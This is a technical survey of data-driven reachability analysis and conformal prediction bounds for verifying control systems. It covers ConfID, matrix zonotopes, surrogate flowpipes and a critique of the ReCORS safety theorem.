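ℳ can also contain models that the data rule out. For the two readings 0.52 and 1.10, the formula amounts to a least-squares fit of 0.544 with a margin of 0.06, giving 0.484 to 0.604 instead of 0.5 to 0.6. The extra values come from pairs of noise values that are not consistent with any single a. Alanwar and colleagues remove them with a constrained version of the algorithm, which can also use prior knowledge, such as which states do not affect each other. On a system with five states, the basic algorithm took 0.008 seconds and the constrained one 12 seconds.

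Even with the correct noise bound, the sets can become very large. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the basic matrix-zonotope algorithm the true bound and compared its sets with those from their own statistical method, which has to cover only 95 per cent of trajectories. The matrix-zonotope sets had on average 2.6 times the volume when the noise moved all five states together, and 47 million times the volume, or about 34 times the width in each dimension, when the noise was independent in each state. The uncertain matrix multiplies the whole set at every step, so the volume grew three-million-fold between the first step and the fifth.

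Increasing the data from 30 to 200 trajectories reduced the final volume by only 16 per cent in the independent case. The scalar example shows why. If every reading is at x = 1, the formula averages the readings but keeps a margin of 0.1 however many there are, because all the errors could have had the same sign.

For nonlinear systems, Alanwar and colleagues fit a linear model around the centre of the current set and add two margins, one to cover the largest residual in the data and one to cover states between the data points. The second margin requires a Lipschitz constant L* of the plant and the covering radius δ, which correspond to L and b in the bound of Knuth and colleagues.

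The published algorithm makes this margin too small, adding L*δ/2 where the proof gives a half-width of L*δ. The bump between samples from the previous section can rise to L*δ, so the smaller margin can miss it. L* should also be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the plant and the linear model, which can be steeper than the plant itself. Alanwar and colleagues suggest estimating L* from the steepest slope between data points, but as shown earlier, this gives only a lower bound.

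The linear algorithm's sets can fail to contain the real system's reachable states if the assumed class of models is wrong. This happened in one of their simulations, where they applied the algorithm to data from a nonlinear chemical reactor.

### ConfID

Set-membership methods need the noise bound in advance. Conformant identification reverses the order: it takes a nominal model and computes the smallest uncertainty sets that let the model reproduce the recordings. The most general version is ConfID, the 2026 framework of Lützow and colleagues, which handles reachset, trace and simulation conformance with one procedure. The nominal model may be nonlinear:

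xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + e_x, yₖ = g(xₖ, uₖ) + e_y.

Here f and g are known functions, and u includes disturbances and sensor noise as well as commands. The engineer chooses the directions in which the initial state and the inputs may deviate from their intended values. ConfID computes a scaling factor for each direction, and α lists these factors.

For each recorded run, ConfID simulates the nominal model under the intended inputs and linearises it along that trajectory. It then solves a linear program:

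minimise c·α subject to α ≥ 0 and, for every run, d = Mβ and |β| ≤ Hα.

The vector d holds the measured deviations from the simulation, and β holds deviations of the initial state and inputs that would explain them. M propagates β through the linearised dynamics, and H applies the limits in α at every step. Each entry of c measures how much one unit of a scaling factor enlarges the model's output sets, so the program selects explanations that keep those sets small. In the simplest case, with fully measured states and one disturbance per state, each factor equals the largest one-step residual in that state.

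The three relations differ only in the constraints. Reachset conformance allows a different β at each time step, while trace conformance requires one β for the whole run. For simulation conformance, ConfID splits each run into single steps that start from the measured state.

The solution holds for the linearised model, and ConfID then transfers it to the nonlinear one. It uses interval bounds on the second derivatives of f and g to enclose the linearisation error, and lets e_x and e_y take any value in the negated enclosure. Whatever linearisation error occurs, some allowed e cancels it, so the nonlinear model can produce every run that the linearised model can. In tests with a simulated planar quadrotor, the corrected model reproduced every run used for identification. Without the correction, simulation-conformant models covered 90 per cent of unseen runs when the disturbances were small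 and 70 per cent when they were 16 times larger. The correction widened the sets by 7 to 30 per cent.

### Coverage of new runs

A linear program in d unknowns has a solution that at most d of the recorded runs determine. ConfID introduces a separate β for every run, but Lützow and colleagues prove that only the d scaling factors count. Now add one new run to n recorded ones and solve the program for all n + 1. The model identified from the n recorded runs fails on the new run only if that run is one of the d or fewer that determine the new solution. If all the runs come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the new one. The average probability of covering it is therefore at least

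1 − d/(n + 1).

A stronger bound limits the probability that a given set of recordings gives poor coverage. Both bounds hold for any distribution of runs. For the pendulum, raising the guaranteed coverage from the earlier 95 per cent to 98 takes about 1,160 recordings instead of 500. Lützow and colleagues repeated the pendulum identification 2,400 times with fresh data. Coverage fell below the level that the stronger bound guarantees with 99 per cent confidence in 5 cases, fewer than the 24 that the bound allows.

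### The industrial robot

Lützow and colleagues also used recordings of a KUKA KR300 R2500, a six-joint industrial robot. Their nominal model combines the robot's rigid-body equations with terms for its weight compensator and friction. They fitted the friction terms on two recorded trajectories. From the other 34, they drew runs of five samples, 0.1 seconds apart.

Using one scaling factor per disturbance and noise channel would have required at least 24 factors. With 24 factors and 200 runs, the average guarantee would be 88 per cent. Lützow and colleagues fixed the proportions between some of the factors, which left 7 for reachset and trace conformance and 13 for simulation conformance. With 7 factors, the average guarantee is 96.5 per cent.

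They compared ConfID with two alternatives that keep the same nominal model. One runs the linear program on part of the data and uses the rest to rescale the result. The other, called the residual box, encloses the prediction errors in a box and rescales the box.

| Method | Robot: unseen runs inside the reachable sets | Robot: set size per output, relative to ConfID | Simulated quadrotor: repetitions with coverage below 90 per cent |
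|---|---|---|---|
| ConfID | 98% | 1.00 | 0 of 50 |
| ConfID with data split | 97% | 1.01 | up to 12 of 50 |
| Residual box | 96% | 1.10 | up to 16 of 50 |

On the robot, the methods differ by less than the 2 to 3 percentage point spread between repetitions. ConfID has a clearer advantage in consistency, because its guarantee uses all 200 runs, while the alternatives base theirs on the few runs they hold back for rescaling.

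The robot also exposed a weakness in the step from the linearised to the nonlinear model. The friction term contains tanh(20q̇), where q̇ is a joint's velocity, and the second derivative of this function reaches about 300 near zero velocity. For the simulation-conformant model, the enclosure of the linearisation error grew without limit over several steps, so Lützow and colleagues could give only the linearised model's coverage over whole runs, and no set size. They left torque uncertainty out of the other two relations because it caused the same problem.

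The unseen runs came from the same 34 trajectories as the runs used for identification, so the guarantee applies only to new excerpts from those recorded movements.

### A neural ODE as the nominal model

ConfID's three nominal models come from physical equations, but the method does not require this. The functions f and g must have continuous second derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks but allows networks with smooth units such as tanh or sigmoid. A smooth network may still give useless enclosures, because large weights can make its second derivatives as large as those of the robot's friction term. An engineer could penalise large second derivatives in training, though the model would lose some accuracy.

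ConfID works in discrete time, so f would be the map from one sample to the next that the neural ODE's solver computes. If a reachability tool encloses the exact flow of the ODE instead, it analyses a slightly different model, and the solver artefacts described earlier can invalidate the conformance. The tool should analyse the same discrete map, or the uncertainty sets should include a bound on the solver's error. Conformance at the sample times also does not limit the plant's state between samples, so a proof that covers those intervals needs a bound on how fast the state can change.

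The coverage bound assumes that the nominal model is fixed before the runs are drawn, so the runs given to ConfID must be separate from the training data. If a large network fits its training runs exactly and the engineer gives ConfID those same runs, every deviation d is zero. The linear program then returns uncertainty sets of size zero, and applying the bound would give a high coverage guarantee for a model with no margin. Lützow and Althoff's procedure identifies the model's functions and uncertainty sets together from data, so an engineer who uses it would need fresh runs before applying this bound.

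With separate data, the guarantee depends on the assumption that future runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, instead of on a noise limit and a Lipschitz constant. It covers only runs no longer than the recorded ones. The robot's recordings last about half a second, so a proof about a ten-second movement would need ten-second recordings.

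## Conformal bounds on trajectory error

Conformal prediction leaves the fitted model unchanged, whereas ConfID enlarges the uncertainty inside the model until it can reproduce the recordings. To apply conformal prediction, the engineer measures the model's prediction errors on trajectories kept out of training, then widens the predicted sets by one of the larger errors. The method works with any model, including a badly fitted neural ODE. Like ConfID's guarantee, the conformal guarantee is probabilistic and holds only for new trajectories that arise in the same way as the recorded ones.

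### The procedure and its proof

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey the method for control engineers. The version they use, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Divide the recorded trajectories into a training set and a calibration set, and fit the model to the training set only.
2. For each of the n calibration trajectories, run the model from the recorded initial state under the recorded inputs. Compute a score s, such as the largest residual (distance between recorded and predicted state) at any time step.
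3. Choose an allowed failure probability α. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounded up to a whole number.
4. Draw a ball of radius q around every state that the model predicts for a new trajectory.

With 100 calibration trajectories and α = 0.05, k is 96, so q is the fifth-largest score. The probability that a new trajectory stays within q of its prediction at every step is then at least 95 per cent. If k exceeds n, q is infinite, so a finite 95 per cent bound needs at least 19 calibration trajectories.

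The proof needs one condition, exchangeability: reordering the n + 1 scores (those of the calibration trajectories and of the new one) does not change their joint distribution. Assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. If it is below q, at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller, so its rank is at most k. If it is above q, at least k are smaller, so its rank is at least k + 1. Therefore

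P(new score ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise this probability. The argument does not depend on the plant's dynamics f or the quality of the fitted model f̂. A poor model gives a large threshold, but the guarantee still holds. When q is the largest score, the coverage is n/(n + 1), which matches ConfID's bound for a model with a single scaling factor.

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but successive states of one trajectory generally are not. Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, point out that dynamical systems typically violate exchangeability because their data depend on time and the distribution of states changes. The usual remedy is to treat a whole trajectory as one data point with one score, which allows the states within it to depend on one another in any way.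 However, a hundred windows cut from a single flight then do not count as a hundred calibration trajectories.

### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The 95 per cent coverage is an average over random draws of both the new trajectory and the calibration set. But an engineer calibrates once and uses the resulting threshold for every later trajectory, and the true coverage of that threshold may be above or below the target. Huang and colleagues calculate that with 100 calibration trajectories and a 95 per cent target, coverage falls below the target in 43.6 per cent of calibration draws.

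The true quantile is the value that 5 per cent of all possible scores exceed. On average, 5 of the 100 calibration scores lie above it. The threshold is the fifth-largest calibration score, so it is too low whenever four or fewer scores lie above the true quantile. Under the binomial distribution, this happens with probability 43.6 per cent.

The remedy is to use a higher score as the threshold. The engineer chooses a second probability, δ, as the accepted risk of drawing a misleading calibration set, and picks a score high enough that the coverage of this particular threshold is at least 1 − α with confidence 1 − δ. With 100 trajectories, the third-largest score is too low in 11.8 per cent of draws and the second-largest in 3.7 per cent, so for δ = 0.05 the threshold is the second-largest. Huang and colleagues repeated a calibration 1,000 times and found coverage below 95 per cent in 3.7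 per cent of cases with this rule, compared with 44.2 per cent with the ordinary one.

Even the largest score is too low if all n scores happen to lie below the true quantile, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the smallest usable calibration set:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 59 trajectories.

| Target coverage | Trajectories needed for average coverage | Trajectories needed for the threshold in hand, δ = 0.05 |
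|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The formula does not depend on the number of states or the length of the trajectory, unlike the grids that a Lipschitz bound requires. But the coverage target applies to each run separately, so a drone that flies 100 missions with 95 per cent coverage will leave its predicted sets on about five of them. To reduce the expected number of escapes over those missions to 0.05, the engineer needs a target of 99.95 per cent and at least 5,990 calibration trajectories.

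Lindemann and colleagues also give a simpler correction, which raises the quantile level from 1 − α to 1 − α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). It is easy to compute but needs about 640 trajectories to give a finite threshold when α = δ = 0.05. With the binomial count, the extra confidence adds little to the final set's volume once there are enough data. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, it increased the volume by 39 per cent at 59 trajectories, 27 per cent at 100 and 3 per cent at 5,000.

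As with ConfID, the engineer must fix the model before using the calibration data, but this method also requires fixing the scoring rule by then. If somebody tries 20 models on one calibration set and keeps the one with the smallest threshold, that threshold may be small only by chance. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for the choice, but raises the minimum number of calibration trajectories from 59 to 117.

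An engineer who already has a reachable set can also test it on fresh trajectories without resizing it. In this holdout method, the engineer counts the trajectories that leave the set, then uses that count to compute an upper bound on the true failure rate at confidence 1 − δ. If 59 trajectories all stay inside, the failure rate is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak compared the two methods on a simulated chaotic oscillator in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026). With 1,500 fresh trajectories and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the holdout method bounded the failure rate at 2.26 per cent and the conformal method at 2.80 per cent. Conformal prediction requires α to be fixed in advance, so to use the observed number of failures, they had to make the conformal guarantee hold for every possible number at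 once, which loosened the bound. They consider conformal resizing useful mainly when the original set is poor.

### Surrogate flowpipes

The threshold q gives a tube around one predicted trajectory, but a safety argument requires sets that allow for every initial state in X₀. Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, build such sets by training a surrogate model on recorded trajectories, computing its flowpipe and widening the flowpipe by a conformal bound on the surrogate's error.

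The surrogate's flowpipe contains its predicted trajectories from every initial state in X₀, including the prediction for a new, randomly drawn state. With probability at least 1 − α, the real trajectory from that state lies within the conformal bound of the prediction, and therefore within the widened flowpipe.

The 2023 method calibrated each state variable at each time step separately and added up the failure probabilities. For a system with 12 states and 100 time steps, that means 1,200 separate bounds. To fail at most 5 per cent of the time overall, each may fail only once in 24,000 trials, so the engineer needs at least 23,999 calibration trajectories. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, replaced the 1,200 scores with a single one:

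s = max over j of wⱼ|rⱼ|,

where rⱼ is the residual in one state variable at one time step and the weights wⱼ put different quantities on a common scale. If s ≤ q, every |rⱼ| is at most q/wⱼ, so one threshold bounds all 1,200 residuals together, and 19 trajectories are enough for a finite one.

They also trained the surrogate to minimise a high quantile of the score instead of the average error, because the threshold depends on the worst predictions. The surrogate predicts the whole trajectory from x₀ in one pass, so errors do not build up step by step, but its output layer grows with the horizon.

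Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, divide the horizon into segments and train a separate small network for each, still starting from x₀. They also change the shape of the widening, which was previously a box centred on zero error and aligned with the state variables. If a model always predicts 0.3 too high, give or take 0.05, a box centred on zero needs a half-width of 0.35, while a box centred on the average error needs only 0.05. Errors in two variables may also rise and fall together, filling a thin diagonal strip, and an upright box around that strip includes a lot of empty space. The new boxes are centred on the average error and aligned with the directions in which the training errors vary most, found by principal component analysis. The axes come from training data and the threshold from separate calibration data, so badly chosen axes would make the sets larger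 but not invalidate the guarantee.

Their largest test was a simulated car powertrain with 27 states and 4,000 time steps, with 10,000 calibration trajectories and a 95 per cent coverage target. For a 12-state quadcopter, they used 20,000 calibration trajectories and a 99.99 per cent target. That is enough trajectories for 99.99 per cent coverage on average over calibration sets, but the threshold computed from any one set may cover less. Even if the threshold were the largest of the 20,000 scores, it would cover less than 99.99 per cent of new trajectories for about 14 per cent of calibration sets.

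Computing the flowpipe is the slow step when the model is nonlinear. In *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2026) train one network that turns the state into a longer vector whose evolution is nearly linear, and a second that turns this vector back into a state. With an ordinary nonlinear model and controller, a tool has to bound 2T nonlinear functions to follow the system for T steps. With the two networks, it has to bound only two, because everything between them is linear. For a 12-state quadcopter over 200 steps, the computation took 0.68 seconds, against 2,153 seconds for the group's earlier method, which bounds the nonlinear functions directly.

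Calibration then covers the error of the linear approximation. Nath and colleagues compute the error bounds once, from many reference trajectories that a planner produces, and reuse them for any later reference from the same planner. The bounds must fit all the references, so the sets are larger than with a separate calibration for each.

| Simulated system | States | Steps | Target coverage | Observed coverage | Total computing time |
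|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 12 | 200 | 99% | 100% | 0.68 s |
| Hopping robot | 11 | 225 | 99% | 100% | 11 s |
| Swimming robot | 28 | 400 | 95% | 99.5% | 21 s |

Each row used 100 calibration trajectories. For a 99 per cent target, the threshold is the largest score, which is below the true quantile in 37 per cent of draws. The observed coverage is still higher than the target, partly because the flowpipe already contains more than the model's own trajectories, so a trajectory whose error exceeds the bound may still lie inside the widened set.

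### Calibrating the accumulated error

Huang and colleagues work out which error the engineer should calibrate if the controller may change later. Their method fits a linear model x(k+1) ≈ Ãx(k) + B̃u(k) to the training trajectories by least squares. For each calibration trajectory, it starts the model at the recorded initial state and applies the recorded inputs without ever correcting the prediction. The open-loop error at step k is

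e(k) = x(k) − x̂(k),

which contains the effect of all the noise and all the model error up to that step. They divide each component of e(k) by its standard deviation over the training trajectories, and the score is the largest result at any step. The reachable set at step k is then

(the model's reachable set at step k) + (a box with half-widths q × standard deviations at step k).

The division matters because errors grow with time and differ between states. When noise was 20 times stronger in one state than in the others, leaving out the division made the final set 554 times larger.

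One could instead calibrate the one-step residual, x(k+1) − Ãx(k) − B̃u(k), and add a box for it at every step. The set at step 5 then contains five boxes, which allows for noise that pushes the state as hard as possible in the same direction each time. Real noise partly cancels over five steps, and the open-loop error already reflects this. With one-step residuals, the final set had 11 times the volume, or about 1.6 times the width in each of five dimensions.

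Another option is to calibrate the states directly. A model-based version measures how far each recorded state lies outside the model's reachable set, and enlarges the set by a threshold on that distance. A model-free version scales a box around the average recorded state. Both gave sets with about a sixth of the volume, and both met the 95 per cent target when the test trajectories came from the same distribution as the data.

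Huang and colleagues then changed how the trajectories start and which inputs drive them. The plant was a simulated linear system with five states, Gaussian noise and five time steps. They used 100 trajectories for training, 100 for calibration and 10,000 for testing, and averaged the results over 20 calibration draws.

| Test trajectories | Open-loop error | Model-based, on states | Model-free, on states |
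|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the data | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Start at a corner of X₀ | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Start at a corner, constant extreme input | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The calibration trajectories had random starts and random inputs, so they mostly stayed away from the edges of the reachable set. Conformal sets calibrated on those states are too tight for a controller that holds its input at the limit and drives the state to the edge. The open-loop error is less sensitive to this shift because the model's prediction also moves to the edge.

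In a linear plant, the trajectory error is the sum of the accumulated noise and the model error multiplied by the predicted states and inputs. The noise has the same distribution whatever the inputs are, but the model error term depends on the initial state and the controller. If that term never exceeds ρ, in the units of the score, for any initial state in X₀ and any allowed input, then widening the boxes from q to q + 2ρ restores the guarantee for every new controller that respects the input limits. One ρ covers model error that may have cancelled some of the noise in the calibration trajectories, and the other covers model error in the new trajectory.

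Huang and colleagues leave finding ρ from data to future work. Without a way to do this, the high coverage in the table is an experimental result, not a guarantee. The test is also favourable because the plant really is linear, which means the training data determine the model closely and ρ is probably small.

For nonlinear plants they fit a separate affine model (a linear model with a constant offset) at each time step. Their test system contains a square root, whose slope is infinite at zero, so the dynamics have no Lipschitz constant. The sets covered 99.96 per cent of trajectories on average. A single linear model would have made the final set 2.8 times larger. The system has no controller, so this test gives no evidence about a change of controller.

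The basic proof would also work with a neural ODE in place of the least-squares model and its flowpipe in place of the model's reachable set. It requires only that the flowpipe contain every prediction and that the scores come from one distribution. The argument about new controllers is harder to extend. In a nonlinear plant, the same gust of wind can have a small effect in one state and a large effect in another, so even the accumulated noise depends on the trajectory the plant follows under the controller.

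### High coverage can leave distant states out

A reachability proof covers every initial state, while conformal coverage applies to a randomly drawn one. Suppose initial states are uniform on a square, the fitted model is accurate on 96 per cent of it, and from the remaining corner the real system always hits an obstacle that the model avoids. Prediction sets that contain every real trajectory except those from the corner have 96 per cent coverage, so they meet a 95 per cent target even though every run from the corner ends in a crash.

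Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many samples it takes to find the full reachable set. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, the smallest r for which every point of each set lies within r of the other set. Coverage does not measure how far from the estimated set the missed 5 per cent of trajectories end.

They prove that coverage does limit the distance under extra conditions. The initial set must have no thin spikes, the sampling must not neglect any part of it, and the dynamics must have a Lipschitz constant L. By the Grönwall bound, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) in time T. Every ball of radius r around a reachable state therefore contains the endpoints of all trajectories that start within re^(−LT) of the initial state that leads there. In n dimensions, that starting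 region holds a share of the initial volume proportional to (re^(−LT))ⁿ. The number of samples needed before one is likely to land in it is roughly the inverse of this share, (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ.

No method can avoid this requirement by using the same samples more cleverly. Liu and colleagues construct pairs of systems whose reachable sets differ by more than 2r but whose samples look almost the same. Their formula gives the minimum number of samples for an initial set with the volume of a unit ball, an accuracy of r = 0.1 and LT = 1. With fewer samples, every method fails on some system in the class with a probability above 5 per cent.

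| Dimensions | Samples needed for distance 0.1 | Calibration trajectories for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 59 |
| 6 | 7.3 million | 59 |
| 12 | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 59 |

Doubling the horizon multiplies the figure for six dimensions by about 400. These are worst cases, and a particular plant may be much easier. The theorem also applies only to methods that use just the endpoints of trajectories. A surrogate flowpipe adds the model's predictions for regions where no sample fell, so it can contain distant states that the samples missed. But the calibration set has no data in those regions, so it can't be used to check those predictions.

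Experiments with a simulated robot arm under a fixed controller showed the same growth with dimension. Halving the distance took about 12 times as many samples for an arm with 4 state variables, and 65 times as many for one with 8. Choosing initial states adaptively, to push the endpoints outwards, reduced these factors to 7 and 23. The lower bound assumes independent samples, so a better adaptive search may reduce the factors further. The conformal guarantee depends on random draws, which an adaptive search does not provide, so the engineer would need a separate calibration set.

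## Combining a statistical error bound with a deterministic proof

The guarantee for a flowpipe widened by a conformal threshold combines a theorem about every possible run with a statistical claim about the probability that a random run meets the theorem's condition. The guarantee is therefore only as general as the statistical claim.

### The two claims and their quantifiers

Let s be the score of a plant trajectory, meaning the largest scaled distance between the plant and the model's prediction from the same initial state under the same inputs. Let R̂(k) be the model's reachable set at step k, and let E(k) be the box of all errors that a score of at most q allows at that step. The deterministic claim is

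for every x₀ ∈ X₀, every u ∈ 𝒰 and every resulting plant trajectory: if s ≤ q, then x(k) ∈ R̂(k) + E(k) for k = 1, …, N.

It holds because R̂(k) contains the prediction and the plant is within E(k) of the prediction. If the widened sets miss the unsafe set, every run with s ≤ q is safe. The statistical claim is that a new run, drawn in the same way as the calibration runs, has s ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α. Together they give

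P_cal[ P_run( x(k) ∉ X_unsafe for k = 1, …, N ) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over the new run, with its random initial state, inputs and noise, and the outer probability is over the draw of the calibration set. Huang and colleagues prove their guarantee in this form, with a threshold high enough for the guarantee to hold for the particular calibration set used.

| | Deterministic claim | Joint guarantee |
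|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Every state in X₀ | A random draw from the calibration distribution |
| Inputs | Every allowed input | Inputs generated as in the calibration runs |
| Calibration set | Irrelevant | An average over sets or, with the higher threshold, the set in hand with confidence 1 − δ |
| Time steps | All N | All N, if the score covers the whole run |
| Condition | s ≤ q | None |

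A tighter flowpipe may turn a failed verification into a successful one, but it cannot raise 1 − α. The real coverage can still be higher than 1 − α. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, 98.0 per cent of test runs had a score below the threshold, while all of them, to two decimal places, stayed inside the sets.

### Covering a horizon of 50 steps

Suppose the engineer calibrates each time step separately, so that the error at any one step exceeds its bound in at most 5 per cent of runs. This does not guarantee that any run stays within its bounds for all 50 steps, because the failure probabilities can add up to 250 per cent. Even if the failures were independent, the guaranteed probability of a run staying within all 50 bounds would be only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent.

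A union bound fixes this by allowing each of the 50 steps a failure probability of 0.05/50 = 0.001. By Lindemann and colleagues' formula, a finite threshold at failure probability α needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration trajectories, which is 999 here. Using one score per trajectory keeps α at 0.05, so 19 are enough. For 95 per cent confidence that the thresholds computed from a particular calibration set meet their failure probabilities, the single score needs 59 trajectories. The union bound needs 6,905, because it must also divide the 5 per cent risk of a misleading calibration set among the 50 thresholds.

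The union bound is exact only if no run fails at more than one step. Prediction errors usually persist, so a run that is far off at step 30 is probably still far off at step 31, and the union bound counts the same bad run many times.

A single score needs a weight for each time step. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) set aside part of the calibration data, find the weights that minimise the threshold on that part, and compute the final threshold from the rest.

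With a 95 per cent target, predictions of simulated pedestrians over 20 steps had an average coverage of 95.6 per cent with the weighted score and 99.5 per cent with a union bound. Predictions of a simulated F-16's altitude over 25 steps had 95.3 and 99.3 per cent. The union bound's excess coverage comes from needlessly large sets. The weighted score reduced the size of the sets more for the pedestrians, and Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that this is because the pedestrian errors have a longer tail. When errors have a long tail, the 99.75th percentile that the union bound needs is far above the 95th.

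### ReCORS

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) combine the two claims with a statistical bound over initial states. Their method, ReCORS, also trains the controller. It models the dynamics with a neural network that maps a state and an action to the next state, but the reasoning would be the same if a neural ODE solver made the predictions.

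The network first learns from trajectories with random actions, then from new trajectories under each successive version of the controller. Its loss gives more weight to the state variables that matter most for the safety limits. The controller's loss combines the task reward with two penalties, one for wide or unreliable error intervals and one for predicted sets that come close to violating a limit. A second network approximates the intervals for the controller's loss, because ordinary conformal thresholds have no useful gradient. The safety horizon K starts short and grows during training.

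Verification then has three steps:

1. Run the model from the initial state of each of 1,000 calibration trajectories and compare it with the recorded states. Compute a radius ηₜ for each step t, with either a union bound or Cleaveland and colleagues' weighted score, for a total failure probability α = 0.1.
2. Draw N = 2,000 new initial states. From each one, predict the trajectory, place a ball of radius ηₜ around the prediction at every step, and check whether the balls miss the unsafe set. Let V be the set of initial states that pass.
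3. Use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average, to extend the result from the sample to the whole distribution of initial states.

The theorem of Ma and colleagues states that the probability of a safe run is at least

( |V|/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) ) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.030. Even if all 2,000 initial states pass, the bound is 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, so no controller can be certified above that with these settings.

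Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five reinforcement learning methods that include safety constraints. For each of the five, they used whichever conformal method produced the better bound. All seven tasks were simulated.

| Task | Safety limits | Verified safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, 4 states | Pole within 0.2 radians of upright, cart within 2.4 m of centre | ReCORS for at least 50 steps; no other method gave a useful bound beyond 20 |
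| Lane following, 3 states | Within 0.7 m of the lane centre, heading within 45° | ReCORS better than the other methods |
| Planar quadrotor, 6 states | Bounded area, pitch within 60°, no collisions | Two other methods verified for similar horizons, but their drones barely moved |
| 3D quadrotor, 12 states | Bounded volume, tilt within 72°, no collisions | As for the planar quadrotor |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | At least 0.5 from the nearest obstacle | ReCORS better than all but one method, whose drone stayed in place |
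| Car driving to a goal, 72 observations | Avoid hazards and fragile objects | ReCORS better than the other methods |
| Two-legged runner, 17 observations | Speed limit | ReCORS best, though two other methods earned more reward |

The 50 verified steps of the first task last 2.5 seconds, and every run starts with the pole within 0.05 radians of upright. The ReCORS controllers also rarely violated the limits over much longer runs, which the method cannot verify.

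The union bound and the weighted score gave nearly the same results in most tasks, and the union bound did best for the planar quadrotor. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the error bounds being similar in size at every step, which makes the optimal weights nearly equal. But a score with equal weights is still not a union bound, so the results may instead have been close because both methods' error balls were small compared with the distance to the unsafe set.

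The union bound also gives infinite thresholds for horizons beyond 100 steps when there are 1,000 calibration trajectories and α = 0.1.

### Coverage at every fixed initial state

The factor 1 − α in the theorem comes from a premise about every fixed initial state. As printed, the premise is that the predicted balls miss the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − α. That condition leaves out whether the plant stays inside the balls. The argument actually needs coverage:

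for every s₀: P( the plant stays in the balls at every step | it starts at s₀ ) ≥ 1 − α.

Split conformal prediction does not provide this, because its 90 per cent is an average over initial states, as the earlier example of a square with one unsafe corner showed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate an earlier theorem about methods that make no assumptions about the data. If such a method guarantees coverage at almost every individual point for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every point whose own probability is zero. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) repeats the conclusion for continuous features, which include initial states drawn from a continuous region.

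For a deterministic plant, the premise amounts to a worst-case error bound. Once the radii and the controller are fixed, a run from a given s₀ either stays in the balls or does not, so the coverage at s₀ is 1 or 0. Requiring coverage of at least 0.9 at every state therefore means requiring 1 at every state. This applies to the cart and lane-following tasks, since the equations that Ma and colleagues give for them contain no noise.

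Extra knowledge about the plant can justify the premise. If the plant has only a few possible initial states, the engineer can calibrate separately for each one. If the plant is linear, the margin of 2ρ that Huang and colleagues add to the threshold to account for model error gives coverage for any distribution of initial states, including one concentrated on a single state. ReCORS makes no such assumption about the plant.

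The theorem takes its third step from Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025). *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* verifies controllers that steer by camera images. It assumes known dynamics and an image generator that can reproduce every real image to within a fixed error. Under these assumptions, a state that passes verification is certainly safe, so the share of safe initial states is at least |V|/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. In ReCORS, a state that passes is safe only if the plant also stays inside the balls, and the premise was meant to cover this condition.

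### A bound without the premise

A run is safe if its initial state passes verification and the plant stays in the balls. Without the premise, the runs that leave the balls may all start from states that passed, so the two probabilities do not multiply. What remains is

P(safe) ≥ P(passes) − P(leaves the balls).

If half of the initial states pass and 10 per cent of runs leave the balls, subtracting gives 40 per cent, while multiplying 50 per cent by 90 per cent would give 45. The runs that leave the balls could plausibly overlap with those that start from passing states when training rewards the controller for looking safe in the model, because the controller may then steer the system into states where the model overstates safety.

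The theorem has two further problems with confidence. First, its left side is a fixed number, while |V|/N depends on the sample, so the inequality can hold only with some probability, even with the factor 1 − δ. Second, the 90 per cent coverage is an average over calibration sets, whereas |V| is a count for the radii actually computed. With the weighted score, 100 of the 1,000 trajectories are used to choose the weights and 900 to set the threshold. By the binomial count, the realised failure rate is then below about 11.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

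Allowing 5 per cent for a misleading calibration set and 5 per cent for a misleading sample of initial states gives, with at least 90 per cent confidence,

P(safe) ≥ |V|/N − 0.030 − 0.117.

| Initial states that pass | Published formula | Bound without the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 85% |
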